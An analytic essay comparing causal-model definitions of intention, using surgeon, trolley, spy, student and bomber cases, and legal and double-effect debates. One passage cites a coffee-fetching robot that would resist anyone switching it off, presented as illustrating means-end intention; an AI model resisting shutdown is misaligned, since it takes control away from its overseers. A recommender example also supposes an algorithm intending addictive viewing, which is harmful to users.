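| Three outcomes | Full health | Reduced lung function | Reduced lung function |

The most likely outcome is the wrong choice for the intended value, because anyone who attempted a rescue that would probably fail would then intend it to fail. Of the three candidates, only the best possible outcome never implies that the surgeon intends the patient's death, which is a good reason for the change Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner made in 2018.

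### What it means to remove a node

Ashton finds the second step of the 2015 rule "a little ambiguous" about removing nodes, and restates it. In Ashton's version, one takes the nodes that the decision can influence, starting with the last and working backwards. One bars each node from taking its value in F and checks whether the agent's best policy changes. If it does, the agent intended that value. (For the decision itself, the check is whether the best remaining policy is worth less.)

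With two outcomes, this check works as long as F is right. Barring life means the patient dies whatever the surgeon does, so she would not operate, and the check correctly concludes that she intended him to live. But if the first step wrongly picked death, barring death means he lives whatever she does. She would not operate then either, so the check wrongly concludes that she intended his death.

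With three outcomes, barring a value is no longer the same as removing the variable. Suppose again that the patient has no chance without the operation. The foreseen outcome is life with reduced lung function. If we bar that outcome and scale up the other probabilities so they sum to one, the operation has an 86% chance of killing him and a 14% chance of restoring him to full health. The operation is still worth about 13, so the surgeon would still operate. By Ashton's check, she therefore did not intend him to live with reduced lung function, and since that was the only value tested, she intended nothing about his outcome. Removing the whole variable would have given a better answer.

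Checking one node at a time also brings back the problem from Louis's second version, where either death alone was reason enough to plant the bomb. Ashton notes the same problem in the case of a man who blows up his plane, which is covered by two insurance policies. He would do it for either payout alone, so he counts as intending neither.

### The sleeping viewer

Ward and colleagues make two objections to Definition 4.8. An agent can count as intending an outcome it cannot influence, and it can count as not intending the outcome that was its reason for acting.

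Ward and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends videos. A user wants either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The algorithm can show comedy, drama or something addictive, and the user watches if the video is addictive or matches what he wants. The algorithm gets a utility of 1 if he watches and 0 if he doesn't. They then suppose that the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which the algorithm cannot cause but which gives it a high reward. They argue that, since this is the best possible outcome for the algorithm, Definition 4.8 implies that it intends him to "watch" only when he is asleep.

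This does not follow from the model as they set it up. The outcome variable has only two values, "watch" and "not watch", and sleep is a value of the variable for what the user wants. Suppose the algorithm always shows addictive videos, and compare this with always showing comedy. Always showing comedy would lose the users who are awake and want drama, so the algorithm intends to affect whether the user watches. The user always watches addictive videos, so "watch" is the only possible value and trivially satisfies clause (c). The algorithm therefore intends him to watch.

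The algorithm intends this whether the user is awake or asleep, because none of the three clauses depends on which setting is the actual one. It therefore counts as intending waking users to watch, so the second objection fails here. A weaker form of the first objection still holds, because the algorithm also counts as intending a sleeping user to "watch", which he would have done whatever it showed him.

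To get the full result, one has to make "asleep with the app running" a third value of the outcome variable and give it a higher utility than watching awake. Suppose the user falls asleep 20% of the time, and that a night of unattended videos is worth 8 to the algorithm, while a waking user who watches is worth 1. Then:

- addictive videos are worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4;
- comedy is worth 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.

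The algorithm intends to affect the outcome, because addictive videos gain it 0.4. All of that gain comes from users who are awake. But holding the outcome at "asleep" is worth 8 and holding it at "watches awake" is worth 1, so Definition 4.8 implies that the algorithm intends the user to be asleep and does not intend him to watch awake. Both objections now succeed. (If the two outcomes were each worth 1, they would tie. Clause (c) accepts ties, so the algorithm would intend both, and only the first objection would hold.)

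The example needs this adjustment, but the objection is right, and it applies to the surgeon too. Suppose that the 5% of her patients who end up in full health all had tumours that would never have harmed them, so they would have been in full health without the operation. She then has no influence over who reaches full health, but the rule still counts it as the only value she intends, because it is the best that could follow from operating. This problem is worse than the earlier one, that full health was unlikely, because a person can try to bring about an unlikely outcome, as the assassin did with his long shot. Ward and colleagues' own definition avoids the problem by tying an intention to the settings in which the act makes a difference.

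### Whether the act would have failed

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff distinguishes intended results from side effects by whether the act's success depends on them. If an intended result does not occur, the act has at least partly failed. Duff's example is Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people who lived nearby. If nobody had died, that would not have made his plan fail, so he did not intend the deaths, even if he foresaw them. Duff still holds him fully responsible for any deaths he was certain he would cause.

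For the surgery with two outcomes, this test agrees with Definition 4.8 that the surgeon intended the patient to live, since the operation has failed if he dies but not if he lives. They disagree when he could also live with reduced lung function. Most people would say that the operation succeeded in that case, so the surgeon did not have to intend full health. Nor did she have to intend reduced lung function, since the operation has not failed if he is in full health. By this test, she intended that he live, in either condition. This seems right, but Definition 4.8 can give this answer only if the modeller has already merged the two kinds of survival into one value.

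The two approaches give very different answers in another of Duff's cases. A man desperate to leave London boards the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester, a city he dislikes. Lord Bridge thought that such a man clearly intends to travel to Manchester. Duff thinks he intends only to get away from London, because his plan would not have failed if the plane had landed at Luton. Suppose the variable is where he ends up, and he thinks there is a 1% chance of a diversion to Luton, which he would prefer to Manchester. He boards in order to affect where he ends up, and Luton is the best place that boarding could take him, so Definition 4.8 implies that he intends to go to Luton. If he rules out a diversion, Manchester is the only possible value, so he intends to go there, as Lord Bridge thought.

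Duff also holds that someone intends whatever the success of her act logically requires. A person who means to conceal a corpse also intends to prevent its burial, because if it is buried she has failed to conceal it. Adding this principle to Definition 4.8 would make its answer about the surgeon less odd. If she intends her patient to be in full health, she also intends him to be alive, since full health requires being alive. But she would still not intend him to live with reduced lung function, and the answer about the man on the plane would not change, since he would still intend to go to Luton.

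Duff's test cannot be computed from what a causal model contains. The surgeon's utilities of 0, 80 and 100 represent how much she prefers each outcome to the others, but not which outcomes she would count as failures. The same information was missing for "reasonably good outcomes", and Duff's phrase "partial failure" makes it harder to supply. One surgeon might regard reduced lung function as a success, while another with the same utilities might regard it as falling short of what she set out to do. By Duff's test, the first surgeon intended only that her patient live, and the second intended full health.

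## Limiting intention to the circumstances in which the act makes the difference

The best-possible-outcome rule selects the intended value by how good it would be, regardless of whether the act helps produce it. Ward and colleagues replace the separate rule for values with a single test that covers both the variable and its value. They build this test in three stages, each fixing a fault in the previous one.

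### The informal test and its faults

In its simplest form, the test implies that an agent intended to cause an outcome by an act if another act would have been just as good for the agent had that act been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would not water them if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

Ward and colleagues apply this to their robotic surgeon. Suppose the robot operates on a patient who had no chance without surgery, and the patient dies. The robot did not intend the death, because withholding surgery would not be as good for the robot as operating even if withholding it were guaranteed to cause death. It did intend the patient to survive, because it would not want to operate if withholding surgery were guaranteed to cause survival.

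The verdicts are the same with the human surgeon's numbers. Operating is worth 69 to her. Not operating would be worth 100 if it guaranteed that her patient lived and 0 if it guaranteed that he died, so only the first guarantee would make not operating at least as good as operating.

This test is easy to confuse with the simple one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's starting idea, which got this case wrong. Here the outcome is guaranteed only under the alternative, which is then compared with operating as it really is, with all its chances of success. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* drops this restriction in its plain-language gloss, which asks whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed to occur regardless. If the patient's death were guaranteed regardless, the surgeon would not have operated, since it would be a waste of effort, so the gloss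 implies that she intended to kill him.

In the second stage, a set of outcomes can pass the test together, provided that no smaller set would pass. This covers people who act for several reasons, like the donor who gives to charity for three benefits at once.

The informal test still has a fault, because a guarantee can give the alternative far more than the original act offered. Suppose that operating also gives the surgeon a 1% chance of a prize worth 200 to her, so that operating is now worth 71. Not operating would be worth 230 if it guaranteed the prize, so the test implies that she intends to win the prize. But she would operate even without the prize, for almost the same expected benefit.

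The opposite mistake occurs in Ward and colleagues' example of a spy in an enemy navy. Minefields lie east or west of some submarines, and the spy, who knows where they are, sends signals to lead the submarines into them. Let each direction be equally likely and a submarine in the mines be worth 1 to the spy. If every signal gets through, signalling is worth 1. Guaranteeing that the submarine goes east would be worth only 0.5, because half the time the mines are in the west, and the same is true of guaranteeing that it goes west. The informal test therefore implies that the spy intends neither direction. (The best-possible-outcome rule has a different problem. East and west tie at 0.5, so by that rule the spy intends both, including sending the submarine east when the mines are in the west.)

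The natural description is that the spy intends the submarine to go east in settings where the mines are in the east, and to go west in other settings. If a signal is lost and the submarine happens to wander into the mines, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened anyway. The third stage of the test therefore limits an intended outcome to particular settings.

### Holding an outcome fixed in some settings only

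To do this formally, Ward and colleagues use causal models in which some variables are marked as the agent's decisions and others as its utilities. They also introduce what they call a contextual intervention. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's equation everywhere. A contextual intervention on Y comes with a list of settings, w, and replaces the equation only there:

- if the setting e is in w, Y takes the value that the intervention gives it;
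- if e is not in w, Y follows its usual equation.

In practice, nobody could ensure the survival of exactly those patients whom an operation would have saved without first knowing who they were. But the test needs only the agent's expected utility in an imagined world where their survival is ensured, which one can calculate.

Their Definition 6 concerns an agent who follows a policy π and could have followed some other policy in a reference set. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if

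1. there is a set of variables Y that contains O, and for each variable in Y a list of settings, with e on the list of every variable in O;
2. for some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set, E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with each variable in Y held, in its listed settings, at the value it would have under π];
3. nothing can be dropped from Y or from any of the lists without condition 2 failing.

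U is the sum of the agent's utilities, and E is the expectation under the agent's own probabilities. The surgeon has only two policies, operating and not operating, so her case needs one more column than it did under Definition 4.4.

| Group | Probability | Operates | Does not operate, O held for everyone | Does not operate, O held for protected patients only | Does not operate, nothing held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
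| Protected | 50% | 99 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Doomed | 20% | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmed | 10% | −1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always-survivor | 20% | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected utility | | 69 | 70 | 80 | 30 |

If the list of patients whose outcome is held fixed includes everyone, not operating is worth 70, which meets condition 2 because it is at least 69. The condition is also met with only the protected patients on the list, since not operating is then worth 80. With nobody on the list, not operating is worth 30, which is too low. The protected patients therefore form a minimal list, and in that setting the surgeon intentionally causes her patient to live.

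The other three groups can never be on a minimal list. Suppose a list meets condition 2 and includes the harmed patients. Holding O at its value under operating means that these patients die even though nobody operates. Removing them from the list means that they live, which raises the expected utility of not operating by 0.1 × 100 = 10. The utility of operating does not change, so condition 2 still holds and the original list was not minimal.

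Doomed patients die and always-survivors live whatever she does. Holding their outcome fixed therefore changes nothing, so they too can be left off the list.

The patient can die in only two of the four settings, doomed and harmed, and neither can be on a minimal list. So the surgeon does not intentionally cause death in any setting. The definition gives this result without ranking the values of O against each other. A setting can be on her list only if she prefers what operating does to the patient there over what would have happened otherwise.

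The heir who pays to have the operation cancelled now differs from the surgeon, although his numbers are again the same as hers. If the protected patients were to die even with the operation, letting it go ahead would be worth 80 to him. His minimal list therefore consists of the protected patients, as hers does, but in that setting his act causes their deaths while hers keeps them alive.

### The cases that defeated the earlier rules

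Definition 6 handles the three-outcome operation correctly. The operation leaves 65% of patients with reduced lung function (worth 80), restores 5% to full health (worth 100) and is worth 56 overall. If all patients would die without it, holding reduced lung function fixed where it would occur makes not operating worth 52, which is less than 56. Also holding full health fixed where it would occur raises the value to 57, which is enough. The surgeon therefore intentionally causes each kind of survival in the settings that lead to it. Under the best-possible-outcome rule, only full health counted as intended, and under the 2015 rule, only reduced lung function did.

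If the 5% would have been in full health anyway, not operating is initially worth 5. Holding reduced lung function fixed raises the value of not operating to 57 and excludes the healthy patients. This removes the earlier objection, also illustrated by the sleeping viewer example, that the surgeon counts as intending the one result she cannot influence.

The man who boards the first plane out of London intends to go to Manchester in the circumstances where the plane takes him there, even if he would rather it were diverted to Luton. That is Lord Bridge's answer, although Duff would still object that arriving in Manchester was never part of the man's plan.

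Minimality also causes a problem. In the running example, holding survival fixed for all protected patients makes not operating worth 80, when 69 would be enough. The surplus of 11 is the 10 the surgeon expects to lose on harmed patients plus the 1 she loses by operating. A group of patients whose rescue is worth less than the surplus may be dispensable.

For example, suppose the protected patients are of two kinds, with a common tumour (45% of all patients) and a rare one (5%). Holding survival fixed for the common kind alone makes not operating worth 30 + 45 = 75, which is enough, while holding it fixed for the rare kind alone gives 35, which is not enough. The only minimal list therefore contains just the common kind, so the surgeon does not intentionally cause the survival of a patient with the rare tumour, although she operated to save him, the operation did save him, and he would have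 died without it.

If the same protected patients are instead divided into ten kinds of 5% each, any eight kinds make not operating worth 70, and any seven make it worth only 65. Every kind therefore belongs to some minimal list, and the surgeon intentionally saves them all. Her beliefs and preferences are the same as before, and only the model's division of the patients has changed. A setting is supposed to be a complete assignment of the outside factors, so one could insist on very fine divisions. But a usable model has to stop dividing somewhere, and an uneven division can then exclude people for no good reason.

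The surplus also matters for the patient who might survive in a permanent coma. Suppose an operation gives a patient who would otherwise die a 60% chance of recovery, worth 100, and a 10% chance of the coma, worth 5. If the surgeon's effort counts as a loss of 1, operating is worth 59.5. Not operating is worth 60 when recovery is held fixed, so recovery alone is enough and she does not intend the coma. If she doesn't mind the effort, operating is worth 60.5. Recovery alone then falls short by 0.5, so she intends the coma too. It seems wrong that whether she intends a coma should depend on whether she minds a little effort.

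### Intention and causation in the agent's own model

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent who intentionally causes an outcome also causes it, at least by the agent's own lights. Their Theorem 7 concerns actual causation, for which they adapt the definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, by which C = c is an actual cause of O = o in a setting if

1. both C = c and O = o occur in that setting;
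2. there is another value c′ of C such that, if C had been c′ and certain other variables had kept the values they actually took, O = o would not have occurred;
3. nothing can be dropped from C.

Condition 2 holds "certain other variables" fixed to handle cases with a backup, such as when one person's stone breaks a window while a second person stands ready to throw. If we hold fixed that the second person did not throw, the window would not have broken without the first stone.

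The proof of Theorem 7 generalises the example of the doomed patients. Suppose an agent intentionally causes an outcome in some setting, but the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome there. Then holding the outcome fixed in that setting makes no difference, so the setting can be removed from the list. This contradicts the requirement that the list be minimal, so the outcome must have been different under the alternative. Condition 2 is therefore satisfied without holding any other variables fixed, and condition 3 is trivial because the only candidate cause is a single decision.

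Corollary 8 follows directly and states that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where the outcome would be the same under every policy. The conference version of the paper numbers the two results 10 and 11, but the results and the behavioural definition of intention are the same as in the longer version, which adds full proofs. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* uses both results unchanged, and *Towards Responsible AI* lists the definition among recent contributions, as a way of modelling intentions as instrumental goals.

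The theorem concerns the agent's beliefs, which may be false. A doctor who bleeds a patient to cure a fever intentionally causes recovery in some of the settings he thinks possible, even if bleeding never cured anyone.

The converse also fails, because an agent can cause exactly what he wanted without satisfying Definition 6. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a well-known example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which Jones poisons Smith's drink and Smith dies. Unknown to Smith, a third man, Black, was watching, and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones had not used the poison. Jones is unsure about Black's plans and powers of persuasion. Poisoning the drink was an actual cause of death, because we can hold fixed the fact that Black did not step in, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it reasonable to suppose that Jones intended the death. But in a setting where Black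 would have succeeded, Smith dies whatever Jones puts in his drink, so by Corollary 8 Jones did not intentionally cause the death. It is hard to accept that a poisoner's intention depends on whether someone else would have stepped in.

A diagram of the model is enough to rule out some intentions, without any numbers. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to the outcome and from there to the agent's utility. The surgeon's operation affects whether the patient's family mourns, but if their mourning makes no difference to her utility, she cannot intend it. Ward and colleagues also show that wherever such a path exists, some choice of equations and probabilities would make the outcome intended. The same two conditions identify the variables an agent could have an incentive to control, which is their reason for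 connecting intentions with instrumental goals (things pursued as a means to something else).

### A gap in the link to the earlier definition

Proposition 9 (12 in the conference version) is the result, mentioned earlier, that anyone who intends to affect a variable also intends one of its values in at least one setting.

The surgeon intends to affect whether her patient lives, so condition 2 holds when every setting is on the list (70 against 69). We can remove settings one at a time for as long as the condition still holds. We have to stop before the list is empty, because an empty list gives only 30. The remaining list is minimal and has at least one setting on it.

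This reasoning can fail with two variables, as it does for the surgeon whose fee makes operating worth 71. Under Definition 4.4, she intends to affect the fee, because holding her patient's outcome fixed makes not operating worth only 70. Under Definition 6, holding survival fixed only for protected patients makes not operating worth 80, so the fee is unnecessary and no minimal combination includes it. She therefore does not intentionally cause the fee in any setting, which contradicts Proposition 9.

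The proof assumes that if the patient's outcome was not reason enough with every setting on the list, it cannot be reason enough with fewer. That would be true if removing settings could only make the alternative worse. But removing the settings in which the patient is harmed makes the alternative better, by 10 in this case, which is more than the fee is worth.

The new conclusion about the fee may be the better one. If the patients whom the operation rescues were safe without it, the surgeon would forgo both the operation and the fee. But this conclusion also means that Definitions 4.4 and 6 can differ on which variables matter to an agent, so Definition 6 is not simply a more detailed version of Definition 4.4.

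### When the patient dies

Definition 6 covers whether an agent intentionally causes a particular outcome in a particular setting. If the patient died, the actual setting is one in which he was doomed or harmed. The surgeon does not intentionally cause his survival or his death in either case. This is correct about his death, but it leaves out that she was trying to save him.

One of Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent is that it must not depend on success. The result still lies in the future when someone acts, so whether it later occurs cannot settle what the person intended. Ashton states the definition of direct intent twice, once for the moment of acting and once for looking back, and changes only the tenses, so that hindsight cannot add or remove an intention. The law of attempts needs such a definition, because an assassin whose shot misses is guilty of attempted murder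 only if he intended to kill. On a literal reading of Definition 6, however, he intentionally caused nothing in the setting where he missed.

On that reading, even if the surgeon's patient lives, neither she nor anyone else can find out whether she intentionally caused his survival. He was either protected or an always-survivor, and the chance that he was protected is 50/70, or about 71%, which leaves a 29% chance that she did not intentionally cause it. The reading makes sense as a measure of whether she deserves credit for saving him, but it makes no sense as an account of what she was trying to do when she operated.

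Part of the difficulty is the word "causes". *Towards Responsible AI* describes Anscombe's division of intention into intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. Ward and colleagues set out to define the intention with which an agent acts, and distinguish it from intentional action. But "intentionally causes" describes intentional action, and nobody can intentionally cause something that does not happen. The surgeon operated with the intention of saving her patient, but she did not intentionally save him, because she did not save him. The same distinction applies to the robotic surgeon. Ward and colleagues write that the robot's intention was to save the patient, who died, and also that "if survival occurred, it would be intentional".

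An appendix to their paper lists independence from success among the requirements that the definition meets. The reason given is that intent depends on the agent's model, not on reality. This is right about the calculation, since the surgeon's minimal list contains the protected patients before she operates and still contains them after the patient dies. But it does not show that the definition as worded meets the requirement, because the verdict also depends on which setting one asks about, and the obvious one is the actual one.

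One could fix this with a small change, by calling an outcome intended if the agent would intentionally cause it in at least one setting she could not rule out when she acted. The surgeon could not tell which of the four groups her patient belonged to, and if he belonged to one of them, she would intentionally cause him to live. So she intended him to live, whatever happened afterwards. She would not intentionally cause his death in any setting, so she did not intend it.

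The restriction to settings that the agent could not rule out handles cases like that of the spy, who knows where the mines are. If the mines are in the west and the submarine strays east because a signal is lost, he did not intend it to go east, although he would have if the mines had been in the east.

This reading agrees with the failure test quoted in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, which depends on what would make the act a failure "in her eyes at the time of action". It also means that Jones, the poisoner in Frankfurt's example, again counts as intending Smith's death. Jones could not be sure that Black would get his way, and in the settings where Black would have failed, Jones intentionally causes the death.

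Ashton has two harder examples, both about the man who bombs a plane for the insurance. In one, the bomb is unreliable and does not go off. In the other, the police sold him a fake that could never have gone off. In both cases he thought there was some chance of an explosion, so his model includes settings where the bomb destroys the plane and he collects. On the amended reading, he intended this both times. On the literal reading, the fake bomb raises a further problem if he was sure the explosives were real, because the actual setting is then not in his model and Definition 6 has nothing to apply to. English law avoids this difficulty because, under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, courts judge the intention of someone who attempts the impossible by the facts as he believed them to be.

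## How the choice of variables changes what counts as intended

Every calculation so far has used a fixed set of variables. A modeller could have divided the same events into different variables, and that choice can determine whether a death counts as intended.

In the loop variant of the trolley case, the side track where the one man stands rejoins the main track before it reaches the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because hitting the man stops it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report that people typically find pulling the lever less permissible in this version.

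They model the loop in two ways. The first model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies, and whether it stops before reaching the five. The hit causes both the death and the stop. The second model has no variable for the hit, and the death itself causes the stop. Suppose that each death is worth −1 to the bystander and pulling the lever costs her 0.1. Pulling it is then worth −1.1 in both models, and not pulling it is worth the following:

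| Held fixed as it would be if she pulled | Hit and death separate | Death only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | −5 |
| Whether the trolley hits the man | −1 | no such variable |
| Whether he dies | −6 | −1 |
| Whether the trolley stops | 0 | 0 |

In the first model, holding the man's death fixed means he dies without being hit, so the trolley runs on and kills the five. The bystander therefore intends to hit him and stop the trolley, but not to kill him. In the second model, his death is enough to stop the trolley, so she intends to kill him. Her beliefs about the lever and her preferences about who lives are the same in both models.

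The usual trolley case doesn't have this problem. Neither hitting the man nor his death helps the five, so the bystander intends neither, however finely one divides them. Giving the hit its own variable also doesn't always make the death unintended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suppose that the man on the ordinary side track is planning to blow up ten other people. If only his death were guaranteed, the five would still die, and if only their rescue were guaranteed, the ten would still die. The bystander therefore has a reason to want both, and she intends to kill him as well as to save the five.

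### The student who wants good grades and a job

Adding a variable removes an intention in the loop, but it can also create one, as in an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers. A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying itself has a utility of −1 for her, but it brings good grades, which add 10, and the grades then get her a job, which adds another 10. The total utility of studying is therefore 19.

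If the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth only 10, because she would still miss the grades. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would follow from them, and not studying would be worth 20. The grades alone are therefore a minimal set, and no minimal set includes the job, so under Definition 4.4 she does not intend to get a job.

This is clearly wrong. If she stops caring about the grades for their own sake, studying is worth 9, and guaranteeing either the grades or the job makes not studying worth 10, so she counts as intending both. Strangely, then, she no longer counts as intending to get the job if she also cares about the grades, even though she wants the job just as much. Definition 6, from Ward and colleagues, has the same fault because it also requires minimality.

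Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If the 10 units are now assigned to the accomplishment, not studying is worth 20 when both the accomplishment and the job are guaranteed, but 10 when only one is. This makes the pair minimal, so she intends to get the job after all. They explain that the new variable separates the means (the grades) from the end (the accomplishment).

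However, the repair works only if the grades' own value is no greater than the cost of studying. Suppose that 2 of the 10 units belong to the grades themselves and 8 to the accomplishment. If the accomplishment and the job are guaranteed, not studying is worth 18, which is less than 19, so the job again doesn't count as intended. Even when the repair works, it is odd that a student's intention to get a job should depend on whether the model includes a variable for how she feels about her grades.

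### The steps of the operation

In a model with one variable for the patient's fate, the surgeon intends him to live. A finer model has a chain of three variables: whether his chest is opened, whether the tumour is removed, and whether he lives. Suppose that once she has opened the chest, her team removes the tumour without her. If any one of the three variables is held at the value it would have if she operated, the patient fares as he would if she operated and she avoids the effort, so not operating is worth 70 and operating is worth 69. She therefore intends to open the chest, remove the tumour and save the patient.

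Under what Ashton calls means-end consistency, someone who intends an end also intends the steps she takes to reach it. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that, to fetch coffee, must get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. They conclude that the robot intends each step, because if a step were guaranteed to happen anyway, the robot could adapt its policy to skip it.

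That reasoning works only if the reference set contains a policy that skips the step. A surgeon usually has to remove the tumour herself, so if the patient's chest were already open and she did nothing, the tumour would stay. If not operating is her only alternative, she therefore counts as intending to remove the tumour but not to open the chest. To get the expected answer, the modeller has to add the option of removing the tumour through a chest that someone else has opened. If that option takes half the effort, it is worth 69.5 when the opening is guaranteed. This is more than 69, so the opening counts as intended.

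Opening the chest also injures the patient. If the injury has its own variable, caused by the opening and worth −5 to the surgeon, operating is now worth 64. With the opening held fixed, removing the tumour is worth 64.5, so she still intends the opening. With only the injury held fixed, not operating is worth 25, since the patient has a wound and still has his tumour, so she does not intend the injury. But if the model uses a single variable for the opening and the injury, she intends the two together.

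Either description seems acceptable, because the surgeon has no need to deny the injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* cites surgeons who amputate limbs to save lives as people who rightly cause harm as a means while regretting it. More importantly, a finer model could not make the patient's death one of her means, because his death leads to nothing she wants.

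### The closeness problem

When an act's victims gain nothing from it, the choice between the two descriptions matters a great deal, especially for the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. They have a stick of dynamite, and they might argue that they don't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thinks that supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse but would have trouble saying how close a harm must be to one's aim to count as part of it.

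The cave has the same causal structure as the first model of the loop. The explosion clears the way out and also kills the man, and his death does not contribute to the escape. The same is true of Foot's medical example, in which a surgeon crushes a child's skull during labour to save the mother, and the child's death is not strictly what saves her.

Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, arrives at the problem through a test much like the causal one. A terror bomber kills civilians to lower the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber destroys a factory, knowing that just as many civilians will die. Bennett asks whether each would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which of his other beliefs change too:

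- If nothing else changes, neither man cancels, because the terror bomber still believes that morale will fall.
- If everything he would infer also changes, both cancel, because the tactical bomber infers that his bombs will miss the factory.
- If only his beliefs about the effects of the deaths change, and not those about their causes, the terror bomber cancels and the tactical bomber does not.

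Only the last reading separates the two men, and it follows the rule for interventions, which leave a variable's causes alone. (Bennett's question takes the deaths away from the raid, whereas Definition 4.4 supplies them without the raid.)

Bennett then shows that the test excuses far too much. The terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would work just as well if they came back to life afterwards, so by this test he does not intend them to die. Bennett answers the objection that no one could intend a temporary death separately by giving a case where the same reasoning looks right. A politician breaks up a trade union so that it cannot strike in December. He knows that it will never re-form, but he doesn't care what happens after December, so it seems fair to say that he intends the union to be out of action only for that month. Bennett could find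 no principle that accepted this verdict about the politician but rejected the one about the bomber. He was inclined to conclude that no clear theory of what people intend as a means will match what we believe about particular cases.

Charles Fried replies that stabbing a man or blowing him to pieces *is* harming him. Bennett answers that even if a man's pulling a trigger is the same act as his killing his wife, he may have intended only to pull the trigger.

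A better reply, from Pruss (2006) in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, is that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them, so their deaths are his chosen means. In a causal model, this becomes a claim about what causes what. If the enemy believes that the civilians are dead because they have died, holding their deaths fixed would make the raid pointless, and the bomber intends the deaths. The heir who pays to have the surgeon's operation cancelled likewise intends the old man's death, since he inherits only because the old man has died. But if the explosion separately causes the deaths and the appearance of death, the bomber again counts as not intending the deaths. The reply also doesn't work for the loop or the cave, where the death plainly is not what stops the trolley or clears the passage.

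Others would accept Foot's suggestion and count whatever is close enough to the aim as intended. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects with a case of self-defence in which the defender can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at close range. McMahan finds it plausible that she intends only to incapacitate the attacker, although she knows that he will die. Yet killing him is about as close to incapacitating him as killing the civilians is to making them seem dead. If a standard of closeness is loose enough to imply that the bomber intends to kill the civilians, it probably also implies that the defender intends to kill the attacker.

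### Asking what the agent intends for the victim

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to do without closeness. His version of the doctrine applies whenever someone intends to involve another person in something for his own purposes and that involvement results in harm, even if he doesn't intend the harm. It applies to the terror bomber because he intends his bombs to explode among the civilians.

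Quinn's version has an advantage for a modeller. In the loop case, the bystander intends either to hit the man or to kill him, depending on the variables. Quinn's version applies in both models, because in each she intends something for him that leads to his death. It still does not apply to the usual trolley case, where she intends nothing for him.

But Quinn's definition groups together cases that seem different. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe Jack, who wants to be alone with Mary and tricks Sam into driving to a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one of them will kill Sam. By Quinn's definition, Jack belongs with the terror bomber, since he involves Sam in something that serves his purpose and leads to Sam's death. But his motives are more like the tactical bomber's, because he only needs Sam to be somewhere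 else.

The surgeon also deliberately involves her patient in something that kills him. Quinn limits the doctrine to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the intention behind them, which presumably exempts the surgeon if the patient agreed to the operation. McMahan argues that this limit exempts some people it shouldn't. Suppose someone sends a rich uncle out into a storm to roll up the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill him, and it does. The request violates none of the uncle's rights, since it would be innocent if the person making it didn't hope for his death, but a doctrine about intention should surely condemn it. So Quinn's approach makes the verdict on the loop less sensitive to the choice of variables, but one still has to know which outcome the agent hoped for.

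The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan would instead broaden intention. On her view, an intention includes the meanings that an agent attaches to what she does as well as the feature that motivates her, so nobody can intend to decapitate someone without intending to kill. But we can then no longer tell from people's intentions why they act. Ferzan concludes that, insofar as we care about people's reasons, we should stop relying on their intentions. The causal definitions concern only reasons, so on her view they would describe something narrower than intention.

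None of these answers is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article finds no clear resolution, and *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection remains unsolved.

### What the agent can imagine

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that the model with a single variable for the man's death is appropriate if the bystander "cannot even imagine" hitting him without killing him. The variables should therefore follow the distinctions that the agent can make. If the cavers had only ever thought of blowing the man up and killing him as one thing, their lawyer could not separate the two afterwards to suit their defence.

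Bennett considers a similar proposal by Gilbert Harman, that if someone thinks of two results "in a lump", we shouldn't say that he intends one and not the other. Bennett replies that a passing thought is enough to separate them. An arsonist who burns down a building for the insurance need only have imagined the fire running backwards, like a reversed film, after the company had paid. He doesn't have to think that this could happen, and just hearing the test question might give him the thought.

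If that is right, the guidance prevents very little, because almost anyone can imagine a man surviving a collision. It also favours people with a lively imagination. Two bystanders could pull the lever for the same reason, and only the one who had never pictured the man surviving would count as intending to kill him.

A stricter rule, treating two results as one variable whenever the agent is certain that they will occur together, would abolish the distinction between a means and a side effect foreseen as certain. The law treats such side effects separately, as oblique intent. Under this rule, the cavers would intend the fat man's death. The bystander in the usual trolley case would also intend the one man's death, because she is certain that he will die if and only if the five live. The tactical bomber would intend the civilian deaths if he were certain of them.

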